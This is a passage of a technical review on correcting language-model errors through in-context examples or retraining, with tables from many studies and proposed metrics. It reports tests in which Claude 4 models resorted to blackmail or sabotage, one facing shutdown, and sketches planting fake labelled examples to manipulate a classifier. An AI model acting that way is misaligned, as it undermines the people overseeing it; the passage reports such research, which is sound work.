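Ghosh and colleagues reached a different result with artificial languages, where 18 open models had to learn which strings of symbols were grammatical. Fine-tuning generally did better than in-context learning on new strings from the language the models had trained on. On other languages, the two methods did equally well, and both generalised only to languages close to the original. In-context learning varied much more between models and even depended on which symbols the language used. So neither method always generalises better. Fine-tuning seems better for learning a regular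 pattern from many training examples, and in-context learning for drawing conclusions from stated facts.

Retraining can also damage abilities unrelated to the correction. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned four post-trained models on 5,000 invented news passages that contradicted the models' existing knowledge. The table shows the models' accuracy on questions about the news and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The gentler version of fine-tuning used a learning rate chosen to limit the damage.

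| Model | News, before | News, fine-tuned | News, gentler | IFEval, before | IFEval, fine-tuned | IFEval, gentler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 15.5% | 40.9% | 36.3% | 80.7% | 65.8% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 20.1% | 35.1% | 33.9% | 85.3% | 68.1% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 26.4% | 44.6% | 38.5% | 72.7% | 64.4% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3% | 35.4% | 32.6% | 85.5% | 75.5% | 83.7% |

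Ordinary fine-tuning lowered instruction-following scores on IFEval by 8 to 17 points. Mathematics and programming scores also fell, while several tests of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Fine-tuning generally did the most damage to the skills that post-training had improved most, as if the models were reverting towards their base versions. With the lower learning rate, IFEval scores fell by only 2 to 4 points, and the models still learned most of the news. The damage also depended on the training material. Fine-tuning on biomedical documents, which the models already knew more about, left Llama's instruction-following unchanged.

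Padmanabhan and colleagues propose context distillation to reduce this damage. A frozen copy of the model is given the start of a document and predicts the next sentence, and a second copy is trained to make the same predictions without the start. On the news passages, three of the four models learned more from this method than from ordinary fine-tuning, and IFEval scores fell by 2 to 6 points.

The engineer could use the same idea to make a correction by example permanent, by training the classifier to label comments without the eight examples as it does with them. But this training could fix only the errors that the examples fix. If they fix 45% of the errors, the other 55% would remain. A model that is hard to correct with examples would therefore be hard to correct this way too, and the engineer would need training data that contains the right answers.

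Even a large number of examples may not be enough to correct a model if they show only the right answer. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests. To correct this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses in the training data also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%.

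However, training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits covering other situations. A better dataset contained conversations in which people asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant answered thoughtfully. With 3 million tokens, it reduced misbehaviour on the tests about as much as the largest set of test-like cases, which had 85 million, and it did better on the audits.

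Retraining can thus fail in the same way as a prompt with eight comments that all begin with "Fantastic". If the corrections are too similar, the model can learn too narrow a lesson from them. Including reasons with the corrections helped in both prompting and retraining, perhaps because the reasons rule out some of the unintended lessons. A company that retrains its classifier on sarcastic complaints about flights should still test it on sarcastic complaints about hotels.

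### Whether resistance to examples is a fault

There is a good case that a model should resist some examples, because anyone who can put text in a prompt can put examples there, including the people whose comments the classifier reads. A hotel owner could post a glowing review of the hotel followed by eight invented comments with false labels, and a classifier that adapts to any examples it sees might adapt to those.

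The toxicity experiments give some support to this worry. Casanova and colleagues found that models that were easy to steer towards the right answer were also easy to steer away from it. Mistral Small had the highest overall rate of corrected errors, but also the highest rate of correct answers turned wrong under one of the borrowed definitions. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they were given, so it was little indication that a definition was wrong. Developers already treat resistance as a goal for more dangerous behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues list susceptibility to harmful system prompts (the instructions an operator places before a conversation) among the faults they found in Claude 4. Gautam and colleagues trained a model not to take on personas from facts in its prompt.

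Resistance to in-context examples protects a developer's mistakes as well as its good decisions. Post-training leaves faults that nobody notices until people use the model, and whoever is responsible for the model then needs a quick way to correct them. Retraining takes longer, can damage other skills, and is often unavailable to a company that rents its model. Many corrections also concern matters that the operator is entitled to decide, such as whether mild sarcasm counts as a complaint. The worry about manipulation therefore justifies resisting certain people or requests, but not a general reluctance to learn from examples.

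For this to work, a model would have to tell authorised corrections from manipulation, but the engineer's eight labelled comments could be identical to eight that an attacker supplies. One clue is where the examples appear, since chat systems separate the operator's system prompt from the user's messages, and developers can train models to give the operator more weight. This would help against the hotel owner, but not against an operator with bad intentions, because the operator writes the system prompt.

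A model can also use what the examples ask for to decide whether to follow them. It can let a company redefine "negative" and still refuse to learn from examples of helpful answers about making weapons. Judging examples by their content works in extreme cases, but the model can't infer from the text alone which definition of toxicity a website has adopted. Casanova and colleagues make a similar point that a model's confidence reflects how sure it is given the instructions, but doesn't show whether those instructions were the intended ones.

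Models can at least reason about authority when the prompt describes it. In one test, a version of Claude trained on the advice data learned from company emails that an executive was about to shut it down. It considered blackmail but rejected it, noting that the chief executive had approved the decision and that accepting legitimate oversight was part of being trustworthy. But this is one published transcript, and a model can't confirm that such emails are genuine.

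The resistance to in-context examples that post-training has produced so far seems to be the reverse of what a developer concerned with safety would presumably want. Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models follow reversed labels on film reviews less often, although such labels are harmless. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, however, enough examples could still bring back undesirable characters that post-training had made less likely. For behaviour that no user should be able to change, retraining has a further advantage because only people with access to the weights can do it, though anyone has that access when a model is openly released.

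### Choosing between examples and retraining

Examples are most likely to fix an error that occurs because the model lacks information about what the operator wants. Signs of such an error are that the model is only moderately confident, the correct label depends on a convention, and the mistake disappears when the prompt explains the case. The irony and subjectivity results suggest that even four examples can make a large difference in these cases. Adding a short reason beside each label takes little effort, and the examples are better without the model's wrong answer.

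An engineer should count the errors that the examples introduce as well as those they fix. For the sarcasm classifier, this means testing the model with and without the eight example comments on perhaps 200 sarcastic comments and 200 sincere ones. If the examples fix 60 errors on the sarcastic comments and create 50 on the sincere ones, they have mostly made the model label comments "negative" more often.

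A confident error that persists after eight examples is not yet a reason to retrain. The model may need 32 or more, and it may respond better to examples formatted as earlier conversation turns or accompanied by supporting evidence. If the error still persists, the engineer should check whether the model can make the distinction at all, for instance by asking it to explain what the writer of a sarcastic comment meant. If the model explains the sarcasm correctly but still labels the comment "positive", it has the skill but also a strong labeling habit, so it is a good candidate for retraining. If it can't explain the sarcasm, it probably needs far more training than one company's corrections can provide, and replacing it may be simpler.

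Retraining is also the better choice when examples work but the error must be corrected every time. If an error could hurt someone, preventing it shouldn't depend on whether each product team includes the examples, or on what a user adds after them. Retraining is better, too, when the examples work well and the main problem is the cost of repeating them in every prompt. In that case, the engineer can train the model on the answers it gave with the examples in place, after checking those answers for errors the examples failed to fix.

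## Training methods that preserve or restore learning from examples

A developer can train a model to respond better to later corrections in its prompt, rather than retraining it to fix one error at a time. Fine-tuning only the value weights, as Lee, Sohn and Lee proposed, is one way to do this. The methods below mostly change the training data instead. In several of the earlier experiments, models stopped using their prompts after training on examples they could answer without the prompt, so most of these methods train on examples that require it.

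### Labels with no meaning of their own

Symbol tuning trains a model on prompts in which the demonstrations are the only clue to the task. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) further fine-tuned the Flan-PaLM models, the instruction-tuned models that had resisted flipped labels, on demonstrations from 22 classification datasets. They left out the instructions and replaced the labels with symbols from a pool of about 30,000. Reviews might have the labels "foo" and "bar" in one prompt and two numbers in the next. To label a new review, the model must work out from the demonstrations which symbol goes with which kind of review. A thousand training steps on the 8-billion-parameter model took about 16 minutes on 64 of Google's chips.

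They then tested the models with flipped labels in both the demonstrations and the answer key. A high score here means that the model followed the demonstrations, whereas in the earlier PaLM experiments a low score meant this. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 in the 62-billion and 34.0 in the 540-billion. None of the training prompts had flipped labels, so the models had generalised from meaningless labels to contradictory ones.

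The gains were this large partly because Flan-PaLM started far below chance. After symbol tuning, the average score was still not significantly above chance, but it matched or beat the original PaLM's average, and on some datasets the models clearly followed the flipped labels. The prompts had only four demonstrations per class, compared with 16 in the earlier experiments, so with more demonstrations the models might have passed the crossover point on more datasets.

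The researchers also compared ordinary labels with arbitrary ones. The table shows average accuracy on eleven datasets that were new to the models, with no instruction in the prompt. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model | Ordinary labels, before | Ordinary labels, after | Arbitrary labels, before | Arbitrary labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 61.6% | 54.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 70.0% | 70.8% | 50.5% | 60.3% |
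| Flan-PaLM 540B | 77.4% | 78.8% | 58.1% | 63.6% |

Arbitrary labels don't conflict with a prior, so the gains in the last column suggest that the models learned more from each demonstration. Symbol-tuned models also got better at inferring operations on lists of numbers, such as removing the last element, although symbol tuning used only text classification tasks. The gains were much larger with flipped labels than with arbitrary ones, so symbol tuning probably also made the models rely less on the labels' usual meanings. Labels normally keep those meanings, and the smallest model lost 7.3 points with ordinary labels, perhaps because it relied on their meanings too little.

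### Spectrum Tuning

Later work also used real disagreement between people to make examples necessary. If two readers disagree about which comments are sarcastic, a model can reliably predict one reader's next answer only by looking at that reader's earlier answers. Alongside their comparison of released models, Sorensen and colleagues proposed Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on many sets of outputs. Each set comes from a single source, such as one person or one random process.

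Each training sequence begins with a description of the task, followed by inputs and outputs from one source in random order. The model reads the whole sequence, but the loss covers only the outputs, including the marker that ends each one. The model therefore learns to predict the outputs but not to write the inputs. In the invented sequence below, the source is a reader who seldom finds comments sarcastic. The description might be "One reader's judgments of whether comments about an airline are sarcastic".

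| Comment | Reader's answer | Probability the model gave that answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only two hours late, a new record" | Sarcastic | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| "The crew found my lost phone" | Sincere | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| "Plenty of legroom, if you are a cat" | Sincere | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| "Thanks for the free tour of the runway" | Sincere | 0.5 | 0.69 |

For the first comment, the model has only the description, so its best prediction is how readers in general would answer. By the fourth, the context includes this reader labeling an obvious joke "sincere", so the model's loss is lower if it has raised the probability of "sincere".

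The random order prevents the model from relying on an answer's position. In one sequence out of five, the developers leave out the description and exclude the first output from the loss, because the model has no information yet about the task. They train on the data only once, since repeated passes would encourage the model to memorise particular answers and become overconfident.

Sorensen and colleagues applied the method to the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on tasks from sources not in the training data. The table gives counts of how the tuned models compared with the untuned base models.

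| Measure | Better than base | No significant difference | Worse than base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice loss | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Free-text loss | 4 | 28 | 1 |

On the World Values Survey task, for example, Google's post-training greatly raised Gemma's loss, while Spectrum Tuning lowered it from the base model's 1.50 to 1.36. Accuracy changed much less. Across the 15 multiple-choice comparisons, spectrum-tuned models averaged 0.9 points more accurate than the base models and 0.8 points more accurate than the standard post-trained ones. Individual results ranged from a gain of 6.6 points over the base model to a loss of 8.6, both for Llama.

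Spectrum Tuning therefore mainly made the models' probabilities more realistic. That helps an operator who wants to know how a group of customers would divide over a comment. There is less evidence that it helps an engineer who needs to change the model's top answer, and the held-out tasks did not include systematically reversed labels.

The method also starts from a base model and uses no chat data, so it is an alternative to standard post-training rather than a way to repair its effects. A company could use the trained model as a classifier, but turning it into an assistant would take more training, which might undo some of the benefit. Symbol tuning, by contrast, improved models that were already instruction-tuned. The recognition training in the cultural-values experiment also repaired models that further training had made less steerable, though only for written instructions.

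### Predicting individual readers in a competition

Spectrum Tuning had a practical test in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition (LeWiDi). In one task, teams predicted how particular people had labelled irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical relations between sentences. In the other, they predicted the spread of labels across people. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won both tasks overall.

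They started from the Gemma 3 12B base model, applied Spectrum Tuning, and then fine-tuned it separately for each dataset on prompts that each contained one person's labels. To predict a new label, they filled the prompt with as many of that person's earlier labels as would fit in 3,000 tokens, about 16 for irony and 29 for sarcasm. They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table shows the results for predicting individuals' labels on the two largest datasets. Lower is better in both columns, and the sarcasm score measures the distance between the predicted and actual ratings.

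| Version | Irony, error rate | Sarcasm, average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 28.9% | 0.156 |
| Only one example from the person | 30.5% | 0.185 |
| No Spectrum Tuning | 30.3% | 0.157 |
| No training on the dataset | 31.6% | 0.191 |
| Neither kind of training | 33.6% | 0.192 |
| Always the most frequent label | 31.6% | 0.239 |

Having many examples from the same person helped on both the irony and sarcasm datasets. Spectrum Tuning significantly improved the full system only on irony. On sarcasm, nearly all the benefit of training came from the dataset itself, which taught the model how people differ in judging sarcasm. The other two datasets had only 50 test items each, too few to detect a small effect.

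The irony figures also show that this kind of prediction is hard. Even with examples in its prompt, the base model without further training did worse than always predicting the most common label, and the winning system beat that baseline by less than three points.

The result suggests that a company training a model on thousands of labelled comments from several reviewers should put only one reviewer's labels in each prompt, so that the model has to work out that reviewer's standard. Mixing reviewers within a prompt would make the earlier labels less informative about the next one.

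### Choosing examples for the training prompts

Putting demonstrations in the training prompts is not enough by itself to preserve learning from examples. In the experiment that trained mT5 to answer "True" or "False", adding a demonstration to every prompt didn't preserve few-shot performance on other tasks. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrast Matters* that the choice of demonstrations can determine whether a model learns to use them.

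Researchers fine-tuned four base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation from English. They also ran experiments on writing database queries and on converting requests in other languages into formal commands. Each training prompt for translation contained up to five solved examples. The researchers compared random examples with examples retrieved for their similarity to the new input, and tested the resulting models with examples ranging from unrelated to almost identical.

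After training with random examples, the models translated hardly any more accurately when the prompt included a closely related example. Even with one, they did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples. This is probably because a random sentence pair gives little information about how to translate the next sentence, so the model learns the task in its weights and stops using the examples in the prompt. As training went on, the models' answers followed the most relevant example steadily less closely.

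Models trained with similar examples made use of related ones, but translated less well when the prompt contained nothing closely related. They also sometimes copied an example's translation. When asked to translate "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into Tamil, one model returned, word for word, the Tamil translation of an example about a prison fire in Iraq, which had little in common with the sentence besides mentioning Iraq.

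To avoid both problems, Malu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of prompts. In half the prompts, all the examples were random. In a quarter, all were similar to the new input, and in the remaining quarter, one example was chosen for its similarity and the rest were random. They also added a paraphrase of the new input, with its correct answer, to a tenth of the prompts in the first two groups. Some prompts therefore required the model to rely on its weights, some contained helpful examples, and some required it to find the one example that mattered. Models trained on this mixture were accurate however similar the examples were to the new input, and were less likely to copy.

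It is less clear that every part of the method matters. In one set of tests, a simple mixture of all-random and all-similar prompts did just as well as the researchers' method without paraphrases. There is therefore little evidence that the prompts with a single relevant example help, although Malu and colleagues argue that these should matter more when only part of a prompt is useful. The paraphrases clearly helped with near-identical examples. But when the researchers added them to the whole pool and always retrieved the most similar examples, accuracy dropped sharply on inputs with no close match, because every training prompt then contained the answer.

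If an engineer fine-tunes a classifier on prompts with random comments, the classifier may learn the current labelling rules and ignore examples that later revise them. These results suggest that including some closely related comments should help. The study did not test classification, though, and its related examples showed correct answers to the task the model was learning, not answers that contradicted it.

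### Changing ordinary instruction data

Developers training general assistants can change how they handle training prompts that contain useful information, even though they can't build every prompt around demonstrations.

One option is to mark those prompts. Wang and colleagues, who found that chat templates can reduce attention to the user's text, used a small fine-tuned model to score each training response. The score is the share of attention the response gives to the user's text in the attention head that focuses on that text most. When the score exceeded 0.6, they added a special marker to the instruction. After training, a user can add the same marker to a request whose answer should come from the prompt. The redundant examples stay in the training data, but the model can associate them with unmarked requests.

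The researchers trained three Llama-family models on each of three instruction datasets, with and without the marker. Training with the marker raised accuracy on SQuAD, the reading-comprehension test, by 0.2 to 2.9 points across all nine comparisons. The largest improvement was in finding a hidden sentence, where the marker raised Llama 2 7B's score from 34% to 70% on one of the datasets. General conversation scores rose in six comparisons and fell in three, including a drop from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10 for that same Llama 2 7B model. Marked examples are rare and may share a style, so the marker could teach the model that style as well as greater attention to the prompt.

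Another option is to add counterfactual training examples, in which a passage contradicts what the model remembers and the correct response follows the passage. Goyal and colleagues found that such examples improved context reliance only in domains similar to the added data and didn't fix every kind of conflict, especially outside question answering. Training on passages that change a country's capital therefore may not teach a model to accept changed labels.

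A simpler approach is to supply a relevant passage with every training question. Lee and colleagues instruction-tuned three base models on the same 29,000 examples, both with and without the passages. The table shows accuracy when the test prompts included a passage. In the last two columns, the passage contradicted well-known facts.

| Model | Eleven datasets, trained without passages | Eleven datasets, trained with passages | Contradicting passages, trained without | Contradicting passages, trained with |
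|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% | 59.2% | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2% | 66.5% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

Training with passages helped most when the prompt conflicted with the model's memory, so it is the most encouraging of the three changes for correction by stated facts. When the training answers were counterfactual, models trained without passages memorised the false answers more strongly and forgot more of the true ones than models trained with passages. Including a passage that contains the answer seems to make the model store that answer less firmly in its weights.

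Models trained with passages did worse on questions that came without one. Among models trained on a mixture of questions with and without passages, an even split gave the best balance. Keeping two models and choosing between them according to whether the prompt contained a passage did slightly better, averaging 56.7 against 55.6 for a single mixed model, but a gain of about one point may not justify running two models. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with small add-on weights, which would take fewer resources to switch than full models.

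### The cost of relying on the prompt

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) measured this trade-off more fully in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each training question came with eight short statements. In one version of the training, all eight came from an unrelated field, and in another, all eight supported the correct answer. They then tested the models on new questions with supporting statements, with no statements, and with statements that pointed towards a wrong answer. The table gives average accuracy for the smallest and largest models.

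| Model | Statements in the test | Before fine-tuning | Trained with irrelevant statements | Trained with relevant statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Supporting | 60.7% | 47.7% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 23.4% | 28.6% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Misleading | 15.3% | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | Supporting | 85.4% | 86.3% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | None | 63.5% | 64.7% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | Misleading | 36.9% | 43.0% | 28.5% |

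Training the 14-billion-parameter model with relevant statements instead of irrelevant ones raised its accuracy by 3.5 points when the test statements were right, but lowered it by 14.5 points when they were wrong and by 6.3 points when there were none. If every prompt contained statements, this change would raise average accuracy only if at least 81% of the statements pointed to the right answer. For the smallest model, the threshold is about 39%, because it is much less accurate without statements and the same change raises its accuracy by 26.1 points when they are right.

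An unfamiliar prompt layout doesn't explain the drop without statements, because the models trained on relevant statements did no better when Uzunoglu and colleagues filled the space with eight irrelevant ones. The researchers conclude that these models had stored less of the subject in their weights because the training prompts already supplied it.

They also fine-tuned only the attention weights in some models and only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, in others. In the 4-billion-parameter model, attention-only training gave 2.2 points higher accuracy with supporting statements but 12.0 points lower accuracy with misleading ones, which means the model depended more on its prompt. The linear model of Lee, Sohn and Lee depended less on its prompt when its training prompts contained no demonstrations, so changing attention can increase or decrease this dependence,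 depending on what the training rewards.

The greater response to misleading statements is a problem mainly when strangers can add text to the prompt, since a model that follows a false statement would probably also follow a true correction. The loss of accuracy when the prompt contains no statements is harder to justify, because it affects every user who asks a question without supplying the answer.

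Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained very small networks on prompts with demonstrations of simple rules, rather than the statements used in the exam experiment. In one task, the network had to flip every digit of a binary string, and the misleading demonstrations left the digits unchanged. As the number of demonstrations in training grew, networks trained on binary and letter strings became more dependent on them, but networks trained on digit-by-digit arithmetic did not. The researchers suggest that reliance grows when demonstrations make a rule easier to learn. If so, the same training recipe could make a model correctable on one task and leave it unchanged on another. Even in the affected networks, accuracy with misleading demonstrations only approached chance, so these networks had not clearly adopted the demonstrated rule.

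## How to measure whether a model can be corrected in context

To judge these training methods, or to compare a base model with its post-trained version, researchers need a score that rises only when a model learns from its examples. Few-shot accuracy, the usual choice, can be high even when a model largely ignores them. In Krishna Kumar's experiments, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B Base labelled film reviews with almost the same accuracy after eight correct demonstrations, 90.7% and 91.9%. With all eight labels flipped, Gemma still scored 81.6%, while Llama fell to 37.4%, so only Llama's answers depended heavily on the labels in the prompt. Gemma didn't need the demonstrations to do well, since it had scored 94.1% without any.

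The improvement over zero-shot accuracy is a little more informative, but demonstrations can raise accuracy just by showing the answer format. A better test changes the lesson in the demonstrations and keeps the rest of the prompt the same.

### Matched and permuted demonstrations

One such test runs every item twice, once with correctly labelled demonstrations and once with the same demonstrations after the labels have swapped places. The score is the accuracy gap:

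$$G=\text{acc}_{\text{matched}}-\text{acc}_{\text{permuted}}$$

Both prompts have the same inputs, labels and layout, so a model that uses the demonstrations only to learn the format has a gap of zero. On the film reviews, the gap was 9.1 points for Gemma and 54.5 for Llama.

With ordinary labels, a small gap can come from weak learning or from a strong prior. Arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" rule out the strong prior, so running both versions helps distinguish the two explanations.

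The flipped-label following rate measures how often the model gives the answer that the flipped demonstrations call for:

$$F=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)=\phi(y_x)\big]$$

T is the set of test items, f(x) is the model's answer, y_x is the true label and φ(y_x) is its flipped version. The bracket is 1 when f(x) matches φ(y_x) and 0 otherwise. With two labels, F is 100% minus accuracy, but with more labels this no longer holds and accuracy can give the wrong impression. Krishna Kumar rotated the labels on a news task with four topics, so that sports articles were labeled "business", for example. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell to 43.9%, but the model gave the rotated label only 20.8% of the time. The other 35.3% of its answers matched neither the true labels nor the rotated ones, so the demonstrations had mostly confused the model.

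A model's following rate also needs a baseline, because its ordinary mistakes count as following flipped labels. Without demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B Base labeled only 40.5% of the hate-speech items correctly, so its following rate would have been about 60% before it saw any flipped labels. Subtracting the zero-shot rate corrects for this.

A study also needs a rule for scoring answers that match no label. Krishna Kumar left them out. On the news task, they made up 12.9% of Instruct's zero-shot answers, and counting them as wrong would lower its accuracy from 76% to 66%. Leaving them out can distort the comparison if a base model produces more of them than its post-trained version.

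### Errors fixed and answers broken

The engineer with the sarcasm classifier cares most about the comments it gets wrong. Casanova and colleagues define a rescue rate, the share of initial errors that a new prompt fixes, and a corruption rate, the share of initially correct answers that it breaks:

$$R=P(\text{right with prompt}\mid\text{wrong before}),\qquad C=P(\text{wrong with prompt}\mid\text{right before})$$

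If the model starts with accuracy a, its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=(1-a)R-aC$$

If a model starts at 90% accuracy and a prompt fixes half of its errors but breaks 5% of its correct answers, accuracy rises by only half a point. Accuracy alone doesn't show that almost a tenth of the answers changed.

Some errors are also so borderline that any change to the prompt can fix them. An engineer can estimate how many by running the same items with equally long demonstrations of an unrelated task. Only the rescue rate above this baseline is due to the correction.

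Casanova and colleagues also measure prediction bias, which is the share of items that the model puts in a category minus the share that belong there. This matters for the engineer's original prompt because all eight of its comments were labeled "negative". A model could label every sarcastic comment correctly by calling everything negative, and measuring its prediction bias would reveal this.

### The response curve

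Each of these scores measures a model at a single number of demonstrations, N. A response curve plots the probability of the demonstrated behaviour, P(N), against N, and researchers can summarise the curve with three numbers.

The crossover point is the smallest N at which P(N) exceeds 50%. If the curve hasn't crossed by the end of the test, the result is "more than 128", say, and not "never". The slope is the gain in log-odds per demonstration:

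$$s=\frac{\ell(N_2)-\ell(N_1)}{N_2-N_1},\qquad \ell(N)=\log\frac{P(N)}{1-P(N)}$$

Using log-odds avoids the S-shape of the probability curve. The ceiling is the level where the curve flattens out. If the ceiling is well below 100%, more demonstrations of the same kind won't fully correct the model.

Widely spaced tests can miss how quickly a model changes as it sees more examples. Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 different numbers of in-context examples from 0 to 128, including every number up to 8. When they repeated their persona experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, the model began to match the personas after only a few examples, much sooner than most of the smaller models. If they had gone straight from 0 to 16 examples, they would have missed most of this transition.

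Models also start from different places. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tried to correct for this. They put statements such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work" in the system prompt as principles and then asked yes-or-no questions about the same trait. Their steerability index after k statements is

$$S_k=\frac{W(p_0,p_{\max})-W(p_k,p_{\max})}{W(p_{\min},p_{\max})}$$

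W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. The distribution p_0 describes the model before steering, and p_k describes it after. p_max describes a model that always answers in the requested direction, and p_min describes one that always answers against it. The index is negative if steering moves the model away from the requested direction. Many of the models had limited steerability, partly because their starting behaviour was skewed and they moved more easily in one direction than the other.

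The index subtracts the starting point but divides by the whole range, not by the room left to move. A model that already shows the trait 90% of the time therefore can't score much above 0.1, even if steering works perfectly. Dividing by the remaining room instead, (P(N) − P(0))/(1 − P(0)), avoids this limit but gives unstable scores when little room remains. Reporting the starting point as well is safest. Miehling and colleagues also steered with statements rather than demonstrations, so an engineer testing in-context examples can use their method but can't rely on their results.

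### A gap in answers and a gap in attention

He and Hu used the accuracy gap to test whether fine-tuning weakens in-context learning, and whether a measurement of attention that takes less computation could replace it. They started with the base version of Llama-2-7B. In each of 480 trials, the prompt contained four demonstrations, which were texts from two classes labeled arbitrarily as "A" and "B". Accuracy was 66.9% with matched labels, 36.3% with swapped labels and 49.2% with no demonstrations. The gap between matched and swapped labels was 30.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 23.1 to 37.9.

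He and Hu then trained four copies of the model for 5,000 steps on the same instruction data. They froze the attention weights in one copy and the feed-forward layers in another, and trained all the parameters in the other two. For one of those two, they also added a reward for the attention measure.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Matched labels | Swapped labels | Gap | 95% interval | Attention measure |
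|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.9% | 36.3% | 0.306 | 0.231 to 0.379 | 0.516 |
| All parameters | 62.3% | 43.5% | 0.188 | 0.115 to 0.260 | 0.500 |
| Attention frozen | 66.3% | 36.0% | 0.302 | 0.235 to 0.371 | 0.492 |
| Feed-forward layers frozen | 65.6% | 38.1% | 0.275 | 0.206 to 0.346 | 0.482 |
| All parameters, attention measure rewarded | 69.2% | 34.0% | 0.352 | 0.292 to 0.413 | 1.413 |

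Ordinary training of all parameters reduced the gap to 0.188. Averaged over both kinds of prompt, the share of answers that followed the demonstrated labels fell from about 65% to 59% (guessing would give 50%). The labels were arbitrary, so a stronger prior about their meanings can't explain the drop. If the drop is real, instruction tuning made this model learn less from each example.

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The interval for the fully tuned model overlaps those for the original model and the model with frozen attention. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but He and Hu don't report a direct test of one. A rough calculation from the intervals, treating them as independent, gives about a 3% chance of a drop this large if tuning had no effect. That estimate accounts only for variation from the choice of trials, not for variation between training runs,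 because each version was trained only once.

The choice of labels changed the gap more than fine-tuning did. The original model's gap was 0.537 with "X" and "Y" in place of "A" and "B", and 0.304 with "foo" and "bar". He and Hu didn't repeat this check on the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning could reduce the gap by more or less with other labels. The loss may require changes to both attention and the feed-forward layers, since training attention while freezing the feed-forward layers left a gap of 0.275.

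The attention measure, In-Context Sensitivity (ICS), compares where the model attends under the two prompts:

$$\text{ICS}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_{\text{matched}}-a_{\text{permuted}}\rVert_2$$

Each a lists the shares of attention that the last token gives to the tokens before it, and the average is over prompts and all the attention heads in layers 8 to 16. Because the shares are never negative and add up to one, the distance between two lists is at most √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.414. It reaches this maximum when all the attention in each prompt goes to a single token and the two tokens differ, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1).

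With the added reward, ICS rose from 0.516 to 1.413, within 0.5% of this ceiling. But the accuracy gap on a harder question-answering test stayed near zero, averaging 0.005 over 50 checkpoints and ending at −0.010. Attention had become sharper but not more useful. The most attended token was a label 58% of the time before training and 26% afterwards, when it was otherwise mostly punctuation, formatting or other text in the demonstrations. The objective rewarded a difference in attention between the two prompts, whether or not it helped the model answer.

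He and Hu conclude that high attention sensitivity doesn't guarantee in-context learning. The question-answering test is weak support for this, though, because the gap was also close to zero in the other three fine-tuned models. Their gaps were 0.025, 0.005 and 0.035, all smaller than the sampling error of roughly 0.046 with 200 questions per prompt. Since no version showed clear learning on this test, it can't be used to identify which version has lost the ability. On the arbitrary-label test, which did detect learning, the model with the extreme attention score had the largest gap.

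The ordinary fine-tuned models support the conclusion better. Training all the parameters left ICS almost unchanged at 0.500, but the accuracy gap fell by more than a third. The model with frozen attention had a slightly lower ICS of 0.492 but kept nearly all of its accuracy gap. Someone who monitored only attention would have missed the apparent loss and ranked the two models in the wrong order.

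The first run of the experiment also used the same prompts to train and evaluate the attention measure. He and Hu noticed the mistake when the score rose suspiciously high, and they repeated the run with separate prompts. The same problem could affect any measure of correctability that developers start to train on, including the accuracy gap.

### Controls for comparing two checkpoints

A fair comparison starts with a base model and a post-trained model from the same family, ideally with checkpoints from each stage of post-training in between. Every model should receive the same demonstrations in the same order, though the format may differ. Sorensen and colleagues used the best of three formats for each post-trained model. It would be fairer to give the base model the same choice, and researchers should choose formats using items outside the test set so that chance doesn't inflate either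 model's score.

The errors should also match in initial confidence, since confident errors take more evidence to reverse. Researchers can pair each error from the base model with an error from the post-trained model with similar log-odds. For commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities, they can use stated confidence instead, though it tends to cluster near the top of the scale.

Matching deliberately removes any difference in priors, so results are needed for both the matched errors and the full set. The matched errors show whether post-training changed how the model learns from each example, while the full set shows how much harder the model has become to correct in practice. It also helps to select the errors with one wording of the prompt and begin the curve with another. Otherwise, some answers that were unusually confident by chance will drift back towards normal, which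 will look like learning.

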